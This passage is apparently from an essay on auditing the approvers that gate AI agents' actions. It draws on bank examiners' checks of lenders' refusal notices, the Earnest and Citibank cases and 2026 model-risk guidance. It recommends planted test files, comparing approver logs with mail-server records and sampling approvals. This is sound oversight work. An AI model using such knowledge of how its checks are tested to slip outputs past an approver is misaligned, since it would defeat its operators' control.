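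Planted tests are a better way to check rare routes. The operator can test each route by submitting a harmless file that the approver should refuse, then checking whether it arrives. The operator should repeat each test with a file that the approver should allow, as Deng and colleagues did, to confirm that the route works.

### How examiners check lenders' notices

Bank examiners have long compared lenders' documents with what the lenders did, but their basic checks concern the documents. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, gives its examiners a checklist in *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024) for reviewing files on both approved and denied applications. They check whether the lender notified the applicant by the deadline and whether an adverse action notice gives specific reasons or explains the right to request them. State examiners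 using a worksheet from the Multistate Mortgage Committee also check whether the reasons were purely economic.

A false reason can pass the checks on timing and content. Lakeside refused Ruth Alvarez partly because of her truck's age, but its second letter cited the value of the collateral. If that letter had been on time and otherwise complete, an examiner with the FDIC's checklist could have marked its reasons as specific. The examiner would have to look at the scoring system to discover that it never considered the truck's value.

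Examiners go further when they look for discrimination. Under the CFPB's current examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), they compare individual applicants' files and, where appropriate, analyse a lender's decisions statistically. They verify the lender's data first, and take a larger sample if its controls over data are weak. An auditor of agents could likewise take a larger sample when the approver's log often doesn't match the mail server's records.

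The procedures also distinguish accidents from neglect. A lender is not liable for a faulty notice caused by a clerical or technical error if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors and corrects the problem promptly. An operator could judge its own staff by the same standard. A single wrong reason code in a regularly tested system is less serious than never testing the system at all, even if the untested system produces a correct code.

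Violation counts are a poor measure of how well lenders comply. The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Supervisory Highlights* (2026) reports 1,155 violations of consumer protection law in 2025, on all subjects. Jarvis (2026) reports in *FDIC Reports Fewest Consumer Compliance Citations In Years* that this was the lowest number since at least 2018, and that the agency began half as many consumer enforcement actions as in the year before. The drop may have come from better behavior by banks or from less thorough examinations. For the same reason, an operator that reports how many failures it found should also report how many checks it made.

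### What the notices concealed

Three recent cases involved reasons that were wrong or that nobody had verified. In each, the evidence came from outside the notices.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders whose scoring models used, in some cases, more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not validated that their method of choosing the reasons given in their notices was accurate. Examiners told them to test it, and the lenders later submitted reports on their validation work. The CFPB did not say how many notices were wrong, and the lenders could not have known before testing the method. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the notices, because an untested method can produce plausible reasons.

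The student lender Earnest had a simpler problem, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. When employees refused an application, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about applicants' education, such as the loan default rate at their college, but some versions of the menu left some of these out. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. In other cases, software meant to generate the reasons failed to produce a specific one. Earnest then asked an employee to work out why the model had refused the applicant, but gave that person no insight into the model.

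DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that Earnest denied the allegations, which also included discrimination, and settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. Earnest agreed to adopt methods for validating every reason on every notice. It must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, a record of how it used the prediction and, for loans it made, the repayment history. It must document its decisions for four years, much longer than the 25 months in Regulation B.

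An applicant who received one of Earnest's letters would have seen an ordinary reason for refusal. Comparing the menu of reasons with the list of facts the model used makes the fault obvious. An operator can compare its reason codes with its approver's rules in the same way before the first refusal. Any rule without a matching code will eventually produce a wrong reason, unless the reviewer can write in a different reason.

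Citibank employees deliberately gave false reasons for refusing credit, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023). The CFPB found that from 2015 to 2021, employees who reviewed applications for certain store credit cards often refused people they believed to be of Armenian origin. They looked for surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan", especially with addresses near Glendale, California. One employee refusing such an application asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use", and settled on "possible credit abuse". Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

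Some employees wrote about it anyway, and their messages became evidence. The CFPB also analysed Citibank's decisions statistically and found that Citibank refused applicants with these surnames more often than similar applicants. That analysis did not depend on anyone being honest about the reasons. A single notice citing possible credit abuse would have looked normal, and even many such notices would have shown nothing without the applications, including the approved ones, for comparison.

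Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB ordered it to pay $1.4 million to applicants and a $24.5 million penalty. The order also required a statistical analysis of such decisions at least once a year, but the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended that requirement after less than two years. By then Citibank had made the payments, and the CFPB waived any alleged failure to comply with the rest.

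An operator can run a similar analysis on its decision records to see whether the approver refuses some employees' requests more often than comparable requests from others. If the approver is a model, the operator can also change the employee's name in a stored request and rerun the decision.

### The 2026 guidance on model risk

Banks also check whether the models behind their decisions work. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management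 leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and rapidly changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple fixed rules. It therefore covers only one of the four kinds of approver for agents, the scoring model. A bank that used a language model to approve its agents' actions could not cite this guidance as the standard it had met.

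Some of its methods would still be useful, including outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. A lender can see whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have. An operator also can't learn what would have happened had it approved what it refused, and it may not notice harmful approvals either. It therefore has to create its own evidence through delivery records, planted tests and reviews of sampled approvals.

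The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get changes made. An independent mail log is of little use if the only person who reads it wrote the approver's rules and would be embarrassed by a failure.

The Federal Reserve recommends that banks validate the models they buy and monitor the results, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. A company that buys an approver may also be unable to see inside the product, but it can still test whether refusals work. It can submit a file of fake bank details, wait for the refusal, and check the mail server to see whether the file went out.
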